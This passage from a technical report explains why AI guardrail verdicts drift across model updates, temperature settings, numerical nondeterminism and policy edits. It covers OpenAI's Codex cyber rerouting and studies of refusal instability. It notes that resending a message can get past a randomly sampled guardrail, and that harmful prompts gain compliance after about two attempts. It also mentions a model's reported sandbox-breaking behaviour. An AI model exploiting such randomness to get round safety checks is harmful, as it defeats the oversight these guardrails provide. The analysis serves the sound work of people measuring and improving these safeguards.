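When a model is retired also depends on the product. GPT-5.2 remained available in Copilot's code review feature after GitHub had withdrawn it elsewhere. GitHub suggested GPT-5.3-Codex as one of two replacements, but the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions* reports that OpenAI had withdrawn that model from Codex, its own coding product, for ChatGPT subscribers. An operator who had built a guardrail on either model would have had to check the dates for the service that supplied it.

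Pinning a model version postpones changes in verdicts. Changes that an alias would have spread over several small upgrades happen all at once when the operator switches versions. But the operator chooses when to switch, and can run both versions on the same messages while the old one is still available.

### Why a better model breaks correct verdicts

Most research on churn concerns models other than guardrails. A more accurate model can still get some cases wrong that the old one got right, partly because of chance. Training usually starts from random numbers and presents the examples in a random order, so two runs on the same data can produce equally accurate models that agree on clear cases but disagree on borderline ones, such as the question about security tags.

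New training data also changes verdicts systematically. Suppose a vendor adds several hundred examples of people asking how shop alarms work before a theft. The model gets better at catching such questions, but it may also learn to treat the word "tag" as suspicious and wrongly flag the customer with the paid-for coat. Its score on the vendor's test set still improves because the set contains more questions from thieves than questions about forgotten tags.

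Vendors can train a new model to stay close to the old one. The usual method, distillation, adds a penalty for disagreement to the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$
L(x,y)=-\log p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)+\lambda\,w(x)\,D\big(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x),\,p_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)
$$

Here $x$ is a training message and $y$ is its correct label. The first term is large when the new model gives the correct label a low probability. In the second term, $D$ measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, $\lambda$ sets how much that distance matters, and $w(x)$ determines which messages the term applies to.

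If $w(x)$ is 1 for every message, the new model also learns to repeat the old one's mistakes. To avoid this, a vendor can set $w(x)$ to 1 where the old model was right and 0 where it was wrong. Suppose the old model correctly gave the question about returning a coat without a receipt a score of 0.30, and the new model is drifting towards 0.62. Both terms push the score back down. On a message that the old model got wrong, only the first term applies, so the new model can correct the error. Choosing $\lambda$ involves a trade-off, because a model that must agree closely with its predecessor has less room to improve.

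*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, the 2021 paper showing that churn is at most the sum of the two models' error rates, proposes a related way to reduce the random part of churn. Two models train side by side, and each learns from the other's predictions as well as from the labels. The paper also adds a term that rewards confident predictions, since scores far from the threshold are less likely to cross it. This term has a drawback for guardrails, because many guard models are already overconfident. Averaging several independently trained models also cancels some of the chance differences, but the vendor then has to run all of them on each message or train a single model to imitate the average.

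A customer who only sees scores has none of this. Vendors could help by publishing a count of negative flips on a public test set with each new version. OpenAI's two documents on the September 2024 model report how well it ranks messages but give no flip rate, so developers have to measure that themselves.

A model update can change how many requests are blocked, but that change alone doesn't show whether the safeguards have become stronger or weaker. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic language model, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the model's safeguards are as strong as its predecessor's.

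Suppose the company ran both versions on the same requests and the old one blocked 100 of them. The new one would then block 45, so at least 55 verdicts would have changed from "block" to "allow", and more if the new version also blocked some requests that the old one had allowed. If "as strong" means that no additional violations got through, at least 55 of the original 100 blocks were false positives. That is possible, but a lower block rate doesn't prove it, and the company would need labelled requests to confirm it.

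The figure also doesn't show what changed. A retrained classifier could start allowing harmless requests while still blocking dangerous ones. Raising the threshold alone could do the same only if almost every request scoring between the old and new thresholds was harmless, because a threshold treats messages with the same score alike.

### The rerouted Codex requests

When a guardrail blocks a request, the user sees an error. But in February 2026, some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to work out for themselves that a different model had answered their requests.

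OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework. As a precaution, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers check for signs of suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity.

In *Ask HN* (2026), a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, a user reported on 12 February that Codex had worked normally in the morning, then became much slower and seemed different in the afternoon. The user turned on logging and posted a log showing that the response came from "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". A later commenter said the problem returned even after they had verified their identity with OpenAI, which is supposed to restore access.

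In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity" and quoted OpenAI's plan to notify people in all its Codex products when it rerouted them. OpenAI said that only an early test version of the command-line tool showed these notices at the time, and that the other products would follow within days.

OpenAI's pages don't include the number of wrongly flagged requests or the dates on which a problem began or ended. The company expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but that forecast covers both correct and incorrect rerouting, so it can't give a false positive rate. OpenAI does concede that its systems may "occasionally" flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The user's log shows that rerouting happened on one afternoon, but not how long it lasted or how many people it affected.

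The cause is equally uncertain. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published a week before that log, warned that people doing security work might be affected "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers". This is consistent with a classifier that scored harmless requests too high, or a threshold that was too low. But in a Hacker News discussion that usefulposter started, connorshinn attributed the wrong flags to a bug that OpenAI appeared to have fixed. The commenter didn't claim to speak for OpenAI, and the OpenAI passage quoted in the comment doesn't mention a bug.

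Comparing requests from before and after could separate these explanations. If OpenAI had set the threshold too low, the wrongly flagged requests would mostly resemble security work and score just above the threshold, whereas a bug could affect any request. The comparison is harder because OpenAI was checking whole accounts, though it planned to move to individual requests in most cases. Once a system that checks whole accounts has flagged one, it can reroute even a request to rename a variable. The classifier may never have judged that request to be dangerous, in which case the request's score wouldn't explain why it was rerouted.

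OpenAI treats API customers differently. It applies safeguards when suspicious activity in a customer's traffic exceeds its thresholds. In the version that the forum user quoted, the customer temporarily loses access to GPT-5.3-Codex and gets an error with the code "cyber_policy". An operator can count those errors, but to count rerouted requests, the operator has to compare the model named in each response with the model requested.

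It is hard to say whether any of this was verdict drift in the strict sense. OpenAI introduced the classifiers with the new model, so many users were encountering them for the first time. That alone could explain the change in service described in the public complaints. Evidence of drift would be the same request, from an account in the same standing, getting different results before and after a change to the classifiers.

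### When only the protected model changes

Suppose instead that the shop keeps its guardrail and moves its assistant to a newer language model. An input guardrail that reads only the customer's text is unaffected, but an output guardrail receives different text. The old assistant might have answered the question about security tags with "Please bring the coat and your receipt to any shop." The new one might first explain why it can't describe how to remove a tag at home. OpenAI warns that a refusal can itself trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, so a wordier assistant may be blocked more often even if its answers are just as safe. The customer may then get a different result for the same question, but the guardrail hasn't changed its verdict on the same text. It is checking a new answer and would presumably still allow the old one.

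Model updates are difficult for a probe because its weights fit the activations of one particular model. If the operator switches to a model from another family, the activations have different meanings and may differ in number, so the old probe is useless and the operator has to train a new one. A smaller update is more dangerous because the old probe still runs and returns plausible scores that may be wrong.

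Sahoo and colleagues tested for that danger by adding noise to the numbers their toxicity classifier used as input. They took 10,000 online comments from the Civil Comments collection, half of them toxic, and used 7,000 to train the classifier, 1,000 to choose its settings and 2,000 to test it. They ran each comment through a small Qwen language model, kept the 896 or 1,024 numbers it produced for the last token, and scaled them to a vector of length 1. The classifier was logistic regression, which weights and adds up the numbers much as a simple probe does.

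They measured its performance with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the threshold cannot reverse a fall in it.

The classifier's ROC-AUC started at 0.85 to 0.90. The researchers then left the classifier unchanged and added noise to its numerical inputs, raising the noise level $\sigma$ in steps. At $\sigma=0.028$, ROC-AUC had fallen to 0.4975, and it stayed close to 0.5 as the noise grew. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, while mean confidence fell by only 14%. When the classifier was 90% confident, it was right 56% of the time.

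Confidence stayed high because log-odds of equal size and opposite sign give opposite verdicts with equal confidence. Noise can move a toxic comment from log-odds of 2 to −2, which changes its score from 0.88 to 0.12. The classifier then wrongly labels the comment non-toxic, still with a confidence of 0.88.

The paper describes the size of the noise in a misleading way. Sahoo and colleagues equate $\sigma=0.02$ with a turn of about 1 degree in the vector's direction, and conclude that tiny changes destroy a classifier. In their main formula, however, $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise in each of the 896 numbers separately. The noise vector as a whole is much longer:

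$$
\|\varepsilon\|\approx\sigma\sqrt{d}=0.02\times\sqrt{896}\approx 0.60
$$

The original vector has length 1 and 896 entries, so a typical entry is about 0.033. Noise of 0.02 per entry is 60% as large, which gives the noise vector a length of about 0.60. Random noise in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the original vector, so the angle between the old and new vectors is about $\arctan(0.60)$, or 31 degrees.

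The 1-degree figure does fit a different formula in the paper's appendix, which adds a vector of total length $\sigma$ in one fixed direction. The table gives the angle under both formulas, beside the reported results of the paper's main experiment.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Angle with noise in every number | Angle with a shift in one direction | Reported effect on ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17° | 0.6° | Falls by less than 5% |
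| 0.02 | 31° | 1.1° | Close to chance |
| 0.028 | 40° | 1.6° | Falls to 0.4975 |
| 0.10 | 72° | 5.7° | 0.50 to 0.52 |

If the experiment followed the main formula, the classifier worked well with a rotation of up to about 17 degrees and failed somewhere between 17 and 31 degrees. That is much less alarming than failure at 1 degree.

The other formula doesn't support the stronger claim. Adding the same vector to every comment's numbers adds the same amount to every comment's log-odds, apart from a slight effect from rescaling the vectors to length 1. As in the example of the five customers, this uniform shift doesn't change the order of the scores, so ROC-AUC should hardly move. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report that a shift in one direction also lowered ROC-AUC to about 0.5, so their code may have done something different from the formula they give.

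The paper's theoretical explanation also has a gap. By the appendix's estimate, the noise in the log-odds at $\sigma=0.02$ has a standard deviation of about 0.6, compared with a typical signal of 1. Noise of that size would change the sign of a log-odds of 1 only about 5% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance. The gap most likely arises because the estimate leaves out a step in the classifier that divides each number by its spread across the training comments. Those spreads are small, so the division enlarges the noise.

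The paper also claims that training a model to follow instructions makes its activations less suitable for a safety classifier. Toxic and harmless comments overlapped more in the instruction-tuned model (18.7%) than in the untuned one (12.3%). But the tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the untuned one had 0.6 billion, so the difference could come from size as easily as from tuning.

We still don't know the most important number, which is how far a real update moves the activations. Sahoo and colleagues list this as their first open question. They argue that artificial noise probably understates the problem because real updates vary in more ways, but the noise could also overstate it. Light additional training might turn the vectors by a few degrees, mostly in directions the probe ignores, or it might change the very features the probe relies on.

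An operator with access to both versions can measure how much accuracy the old probe has lost by running the same labelled messages through each version and applying the probe to the activations. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier after every model update. Retraining fits the probe to the new activations, but it also changes some verdicts on messages near the threshold.

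## What does temperature change, and why do verdicts vary even at zero?

Sampling temperature affects how software randomly picks a word from the model's logits. A guardrail that takes its verdict from that word may therefore change its verdict when the temperature changes. A probe that scores the question about security tags at 0.48 gives the same score at every temperature, because it doesn't use the sampled word.

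Temperature can also affect a score calculated from the probabilities an API reports. If the vendor divides the logits by the temperature before computing those probabilities, the score changes with temperature even though the operator ignores the sampled word. An operator can check for this by sending the same message at two temperatures and comparing the probabilities.

### Drawing one of two labels

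Suppose the model can only write "safe" or "unsafe". Sampling at temperature $T$ divides both logits by $T$ before turning them into probabilities, so the chance of "unsafe" is

$$
p_T=\frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}/T}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}/T}+e^{z_{\text{safe}}/T}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell/T}}
$$

where $\ell=z_{\text{unsafe}}-z_{\text{safe}}$ is the log-odds at a temperature of 1. Two independent calls disagree if the first draws "unsafe" and the second "safe", or the other way round. Each of these has probability $p_T(1-p_T)$, which gives

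$$
P(\text{two calls disagree})=2\,p_T\,(1-p_T)
$$

The table applies both formulas to three messages. Each cell gives the chance of "unsafe", then the chance that two calls disagree.

| Chance of "unsafe" at $T=1$ | $T=0.5$ | $T=1$ | $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.46, 50% | 0.48, 50% | 0.49, 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.69, 43% | 0.60, 48% | 0.55, 49% |
| 0.99 | 0.9999, 0.02% | 0.99, 2% | 0.91, 17% |

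Raising the temperature mostly adds flips on messages that the guardrail used to judge consistently. Lowering it a little barely reduces flips on borderline messages. At a temperature of 0.1, the question about tags (first row) still has a 31% chance of being judged "unsafe", and two calls disagree 43% of the time. At 0.01, only about one call in 3,000 returns "unsafe".

Because verdicts are drawn at random, a user who gets an error may also get through by sending the same message again. At least one of $k$ attempts passes with probability $1-p_T^k$. For the message in the last row, this probability for five attempts is 5% at a temperature of 1 and 38% at 2. These flips come from run-to-run noise, not evasion in the sense used earlier, because the user hasn't changed the message.

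Temperature affects scores built from reported probabilities differently, because they don't involve sampling. A message that scores 0.70 has log-odds of 0.85. If the API applies a temperature of 0.7, it divides the log-odds by 0.7 to give 1.21, and the score becomes 0.77. An operator with a threshold of 0.75 now blocks a message that used to pass. Multiplying the log-odds by 0.7 restores the original score. Normalising over the two labels doesn't, because the temperature has changed the ratio between their probabilities. As with temperature scaling, dividing the log-odds never moves a score across 0.5.

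The two-label formula is only an approximation when the model can write any of, say, 100,000 tokens. Raising the temperature makes the unlikely ones more probable. If every other token has a logit 15 below the leading label's, those tokens share about 3% of the probability at a temperature of 1 and about 98% at 2, so the guardrail would mostly write nonsense. Software can prevent this by permitting only the two labels. A top-p limit also helps. It keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set amount, and discards the rest. With a limit of 0.95, a label with a probability of 0.99 is the only token left, and the 2% disagreement disappears. Both labels remain for the question about tags, so its verdict still varies.

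Another option is to fix the random seed, the number from which software generates its draws. If every request starts from the same seed, repeated calls agree. But for a guardrail that writes a single word, the seed in effect sets an arbitrary threshold. If it produces a draw of 0.37, for example, the software writes "unsafe" for every message whose chance of "unsafe" is above 0.37. Another seed would set a different threshold. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) adds that a seed reproduces an output only if the model, its input and the numerical conditions also match, and that customers of a managed service usually can't control those conditions.

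### Voting and averaging

An operator might call the guardrail five times and take the majority verdict. For a message with a 0.60 chance of "unsafe", the majority is "unsafe" with probability

$$
\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k}\approx 0.68
$$

Two such votes still disagree 43% of the time, no better than single calls at half the temperature. To get "unsafe" in 95% of votes, the operator would need about 65 calls per vote. Voting works much better on messages that are fairly clear. When a single call has a 0.90 probability of returning "unsafe", using five calls per vote cuts the disagreement from 18% to under 2%.

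If the label probabilities are available, reading them is better than voting over repeated calls. A guardrail that writes only a label gives the message above a score of 0.60 on every call, apart from small numerical differences, so one call is enough, and a threshold of 0.5 always blocks the message. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of language models that check other models' reasoning, calls the sampled verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the score because a single yes or no discards most of the information about how messages rank. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses this information by taking a guard model's score, instead of its label, as a graded reward for training other models.

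The same verdict may correspond to several tokens, such as versions with and without a capital letter, and *Auditing the Judge* adds up the probabilities of all the tokens for each verdict before normalising. Commercial APIs may also report only the most likely tokens (20 in the case that paper examines), so the less likely verdict can be missing from the list when the probabilities are very one-sided.

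### Guardrails that reason before they answer

Averaging becomes useful when the score itself varies from call to call, as it does if the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Chance then enters with the reasoning. Writing $r$ for a piece of reasoning the model might produce, $P(r)$ for its probability and $s(r)$ for the score that follows it, the overall chance of "unsafe" is

$$
P(\text{unsafe})=\sum_r P(r)\,s(r)
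$$

Suppose that in 60% of runs, the model's written reasoning about security tags leads to the conclusion that the customer is planning a theft, and to a score of 0.99. In the other 40%, it leads to the conclusion that the customer owns the coat, and to a score of 0.01. Each run looks 99% certain, yet two runs disagree 48% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero for only the final word would change almost nothing, because hardly any uncertainty is left by then.

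*Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of language models as judges, examined the probabilities of the verdict token to see whether a judge had come close to answering "conflicting". The probabilities couldn't show this, because the judge had already reached a verdict in its written reasoning and the label only repeated it.

Measurements of Na's reasoning guardrail show the same problem, with extreme scores and 2.5% of verdicts changed. An operator can average the scores from several runs, but when the scores are so extreme, the average of five is practically the share of "unsafe" votes. If a message's verdicts split 60 to 40, five votes give only a rough estimate of that split.

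Setting the temperature to zero isn't always an option for these models. *SLMJury* (2026), which compares small language models as judges, found that models which always reason first can't produce valid output without random sampling, and it ran its reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6. Providers of hosted models can also disallow zero. *BELLS-O* (2026), a guardrail benchmark, used a temperature of 0 wherever the provider accepted it, but ran OpenAI's GPT-5 series at the provider's default setting. This implies that OpenAI didn't accept 0 for those models, so an operator who builds a guardrail on one of them has to accept random variation in its verdicts or pay for repeated calls.

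Limits on output length can also cause flips. When *SLMJury* allowed only 10 tokens, the models that always reason used them all before reaching a verdict. A realistic limit is far higher, but sampled reasoning varies in length, so it may fit on one call and exceed the limit on the next. If a gateway treats a missing verdict as a failed call and blocks the request, the customer sees a flip that has little to do with the message.

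### How often chat models change their refusals

Temperature's effect on guardrails does not seem to have been measured in as much detail as its effect on a related decision, whether a chat model refuses or answers a harmful request. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, with a different seed each time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

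The table gives the share of prompts whose five answers at a given temperature did not all get the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

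More than half of the average increase had occurred by a temperature of 0.3. That fits the two-label formula, in which even a modest temperature makes near-ties unstable.

These percentages are higher than the flip rate between two runs, because five answers have more chances to differ than two. Larsen also reports that, on average, 97.7% of answers agreed with the majority at zero and 94.2% at 1.0. Together, the two sets of figures imply that two answers to the same prompt disagreed about 4% of the time at zero and 10% at 1.0. Using three labels also raises the flip rate. Across all 20 settings, 24.9% of prompts flipped on average, but this falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals.

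Most of the instability came from ambiguous requests. Of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm were unstable. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so the groups are rough, but one would expect the same pattern in a guardrail, with verdicts changing most often on borderline messages.

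Larsen also estimated the expected number of attempts needed to get a model to comply with a prompt. The median was two among the 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced compliance at least once. This figure excludes combinations that never produced compliance, so it doesn't describe the typical prompt.

At temperature zero, a single answer seemed fairly representative of repeated samples. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer matched the majority of five on 98.7% of prompts at zero and 90.3% at 1.0. A vote of three matched that majority on 94.8% of prompts at 1.0. These figures slightly overstate the agreement because Larsen drew the one or three answers from the same five that formed the majority.

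The study has one author and tested small models. All its prompts were harmful, so it can't show how often temperature causes false positives. It also tested chat models, which write whole answers, whereas many guardrails choose one label, so 7.8% and 19.4% aren't forecasts for a guardrail.

Some of the flips came from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0. Larsen looked at prompts where a model gave exactly the same answer all five times at temperature zero. The judge labelled those identical answers inconsistently for 1 of 643 Llama prompts and 9 of 154 Qwen 2.5 prompts. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of the 81 flips that Larsen counted for Qwen 2.5 at zero.

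That check may be the most relevant result in the paper for an operator, because the judge, like a guardrail built on a general-purpose model, reads a fixed text and writes a label. Across all temperatures, it gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama answers and 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 answers. The judge is an older model with three labels, but the gap between the two figures suggests that how often the label changes depends heavily on the text.

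*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that, on some prompts, chat models alternated between refusing and complying with every setting held constant, and that temperature mattered more as the number of repetitions grew. The paper calls this "guardrail instability", using "guardrail" to mean the models' own refusals rather than a separate filter.

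### Why temperature zero isn't deterministic

The formula for $p_T$ is undefined at $T=0$, so software picks the most likely token instead of sampling. This is called greedy decoding. It should give the same output every time, and researchers often assume that it does. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that includes guard models, sets the temperature to 0 "to ensure reproducibility". But in Larsen's results at temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer all five times for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

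The variation starts with rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision and round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of its terms. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

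A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the number of requests in the batch determines how its software splits up the sums. The customer's question about tags may run alone at night and alongside 31 other requests at noon. Its logits will differ slightly between the two runs, even though the other users' text isn't used to calculate them. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one has the higher logit.

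A customer sees variation because the other requests to the server keep changing. Given exactly the same set of requests, a server returns exactly the same output. Another explanation is that the graphics processor (GPU), which runs many threads at once, may add up their results in whatever order they finish. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the changing order to thread scheduling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, disputes this. It reports that running the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical results down to the last bit, and that a language model normally computes its logits without any operation that depends on which thread finishes first.

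Later measurements support this. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same texts twice without batching, then compared the results with a batched run. The two unbatched runs agreed on every token in every valid experiment.

Thinking Machines Lab also measured how much outputs vary by asking a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. It got 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

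At temperature zero, a guardrail that writes one word should give stable verdicts on most messages, because its output has only one chance to diverge. A guardrail that reasons for several hundred tokens can diverge at any of them, and a small early difference can lead to a different conclusion. Yuan and colleagues found a similar contrast on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, when they varied the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. Across 12 set-ups, the standard deviation in accuracy was 9.2 percentage points for a reasoning model and 1.7 points for a model of the same size that didn't reason at length.

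Real guardrails also vary at temperature zero. *BELLS-O* ran its guardrails five times and reports a spread of 0.1 points for OpenAI's moderation service on a set of 1,400 prompts, 0.2 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.6 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The available figures are only totals, so they don't show verdict changes that cancel out.

### How far the scores move

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. They ran four open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters 50 times on the same questions, with random other questions in the batch, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of those probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, while roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large variations occurred for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, and there was almost no variation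 near 0 and 1.

The logits themselves varied by similar amounts everywhere. The difference arises when software converts them into probabilities. For two labels, a small change $\Delta\ell$ in the log-odds changes the score by about

$$
\Delta s\approx s(1-s)\,\Delta\ell
$$

A change of 0.1 moves a score of 0.50 by 0.025, but a score of 0.99 by only 0.001. Fu and colleagues add that numerical variation can reverse the ranking of two tokens, which temperature can't do.

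Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured the same change in log-odds directly, as the gap between the two leading tokens, and found that it depended on the number format. In BF16, the 16-bit format that Fu and colleagues describe as common for running language models, the typical change for a small Qwen model was 0.084, and one change in 1,000 exceeded 0.375. The typical change was 0.011 in FP16, which keeps more digits, and about 0.00001 in 32-bit FP32. In a comparison of unbatched runs with batches of 32 over 32,640 steps, the most likely token changed 320 times in BF16, 45 times in FP16 and never in FP32.

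The question about security tags scores 0.48, which is log-odds of −0.08. If a guardrail had the same numerical noise as that small model, a typical BF16 change in the right direction would be enough to flip the verdict at a threshold of 0.5. This applies to guardrails that read scores as much as to those that write words. In guardrails that read scores, the messages at risk are those that score close to the operator's threshold, such as 0.745 when the threshold is 0.75.

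Yuan and colleagues give an example of a near-tie. In one set-up, a model assigned the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, with the same input, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The log-odds between the words differed by only 0.125 across the two set-ups.

Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, up to 16 requests, but Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found practically no difference between batches of 2 and 64. Fu and colleagues compared runs with one another, while Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared each batch with an unbatched run, which may explain the discrepancy.

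Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that batching changed the gap at over half of the steps with 256-token inputs, but changed nothing with 512-token inputs at any batch size they tried. An operator who tests a guardrail with a long policy text might therefore get the same verdict every time, then see verdicts vary after shortening the policy.

### Removing the variation, and what it costs

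Thinking Machines Lab addressed this by replacing the operations that add up numbers with versions that add them in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical, but the model ran slower. A standard server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short outputs from an 8-billion-parameter model. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with an improved attention component took 42, about 60% longer than the standard server. The company hadn't put much effort into optimising the deterministic version.

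Operators who host their own guardrail can use this approach or calculate in 32-bit precision (FP32), but customers of a hosted service can't do either. SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, has a deterministic mode that builds on the same work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Running the model entirely in FP32 takes roughly twice the memory and computation, by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's estimate. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which saves some of the memory.

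A system can also recheck only the doubtful cases. MarginGate (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) recalculates a token when the two leading candidates are close. On Llama 3.1 8B, it had to recheck 18.6% of steps to make whole outputs repeatable. A guardrail that writes one label would need the check only for messages near the threshold.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty themselves tried to train the near-ties away. They added a penalty to the usual training loss whenever the gap between the two leading logits was smaller than a margin $m$:

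$$
L=L_{\text{usual}}+\lambda\,\max\!\big(0,\;m-(z_{(1)}-z_{(2)})\big)
$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two largest logits, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The value of $m$ is twice the logit change that batching exceeds only once in 1,000 steps, because the leading logit might fall by that much while the runner-up rises by the same amount.

On school mathematics problems, the number of changed tokens fell by 35%, from 197 with ordinary fine-tuning to 128. The share of answers that differed between unbatched and batched runs fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining flips occurred at gaps as wide as before, and the benefit didn't extend to programming problems. All the trained models had fewer than 0.5 billion parameters, and none was a guardrail.

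Applying the penalty to a guardrail would also push borderline scores towards 0 or 1. The question about security tags might then get the same verdict more often, but its score would no longer show that the decision was close.

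## What happens when the system prompt or policy text is revised?

A guardrail built on a language model receives instructions before the message. Adding one sentence to those instructions can change its verdict on the question about security tags, even if the model, its settings and the question stay the same.

### Who writes the instructions

The guardrail's policy text contains its rules. On the Databricks gateway, an operator can write up to 5,000 characters of policy text, and only people with permission to manage the endpoint can set up its guardrails. The shop's customers never see the text, so they learn of an edit, if at all, when a message that used to pass gets an error.

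The developers of the shop's assistant write a separate system prompt for the protected model to set its tone and tasks. Databricks advises operators not to refer to this prompt in their policy text, because its guardrails don't receive it. But an operator's own software could pass it to a guardrail, and then every edit to the prompt would also change the guardrail's input. The developers might replace "You help customers of a clothing shop" with "You help our security staff", which makes a question about tags look more innocent, and not think to tell whoever runs the guardrail. A probe's input always depends on the system prompt, because the protected model processes that prompt before it computes activations for the message.

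Vendors add their own instructions. Databricks maintains built-in policies and also appends output-format instructions to every prompt an operator writes. If the operator adds "respond with YES or NO", the instructions conflict and the gateway can no longer parse the answer. If Databricks reworded its policies or its format instructions, the operator might not hear about it. The gateway can log every request it sends to the guardrail's model, so comparing an old request with a new one should reveal the edit if the log holds the full prompt.

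*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) points out that general-purpose models are supposed to follow an operator's moderation rules only where these agree with higher-ranking instructions. A vendor's edit to those instructions could therefore weaken a rule that the operator hasn't changed.

### Why one sentence can move every score

Write $\pi$ for the instructions and $s(x,\pi)$ for the score of message $x$ under them. The score is the model's estimate of the chance of a violation, given both. Replacing $\pi$ with $\pi'$ shifts the message's log-odds by

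$$
\delta(x)=\ell\big(s(x,\pi')\big)-\ell\big(s(x,\pi)\big)
$$

and this shift can be different for every message. In a program made of separate rules, editing the rule about theft leaves the result for "Do you sell gift cards?" exactly as it was. A language model doesn't keep its rules apart like that. It computes the logits of "safe" and "unsafe" from all the text in front of it, so a new sentence about theft can also move the score of a question about gift cards.

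Only some edits are meant to change the guardrail's verdicts. Suppose the shop's policy contains the clause "Flag messages that ask for help with shoplifting", and the right verdict on the question about tags is "allow".

| What the operator changes | Revised clause | Right verdict on the question about tags |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Flag messages that ask for help with shoplifting or ask how to remove security tags. | Becomes "block" |
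| The wording | Flag messages that seek assistance in stealing from shops. | Stays "allow" |
| The format, order or examples | The old sentence, now a bullet point below the clause on fraud, with "How do I walk out without paying?" as an example to flag. | Stays "allow" |

Only a change of rule is meant to change verdicts. A revision changes the rule if it changes the right verdict on any message, but this isn't always easy to recognise. Replacing "must not" with "should avoid" looks like a change of wording but weakens the rule, and adding the question about tags as an example to flag would settle a case that the clause had left open.

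### Rewording a policy

Language models are known to be sensitive to the form of their instructions. Sclar and colleagues showed in 2024 that even capital letters and spacing affect results on general tasks. Hua and colleagues later cautioned that crude scoring methods exaggerate the effect, for example when software fails to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format. Neither group studied moderation policies.

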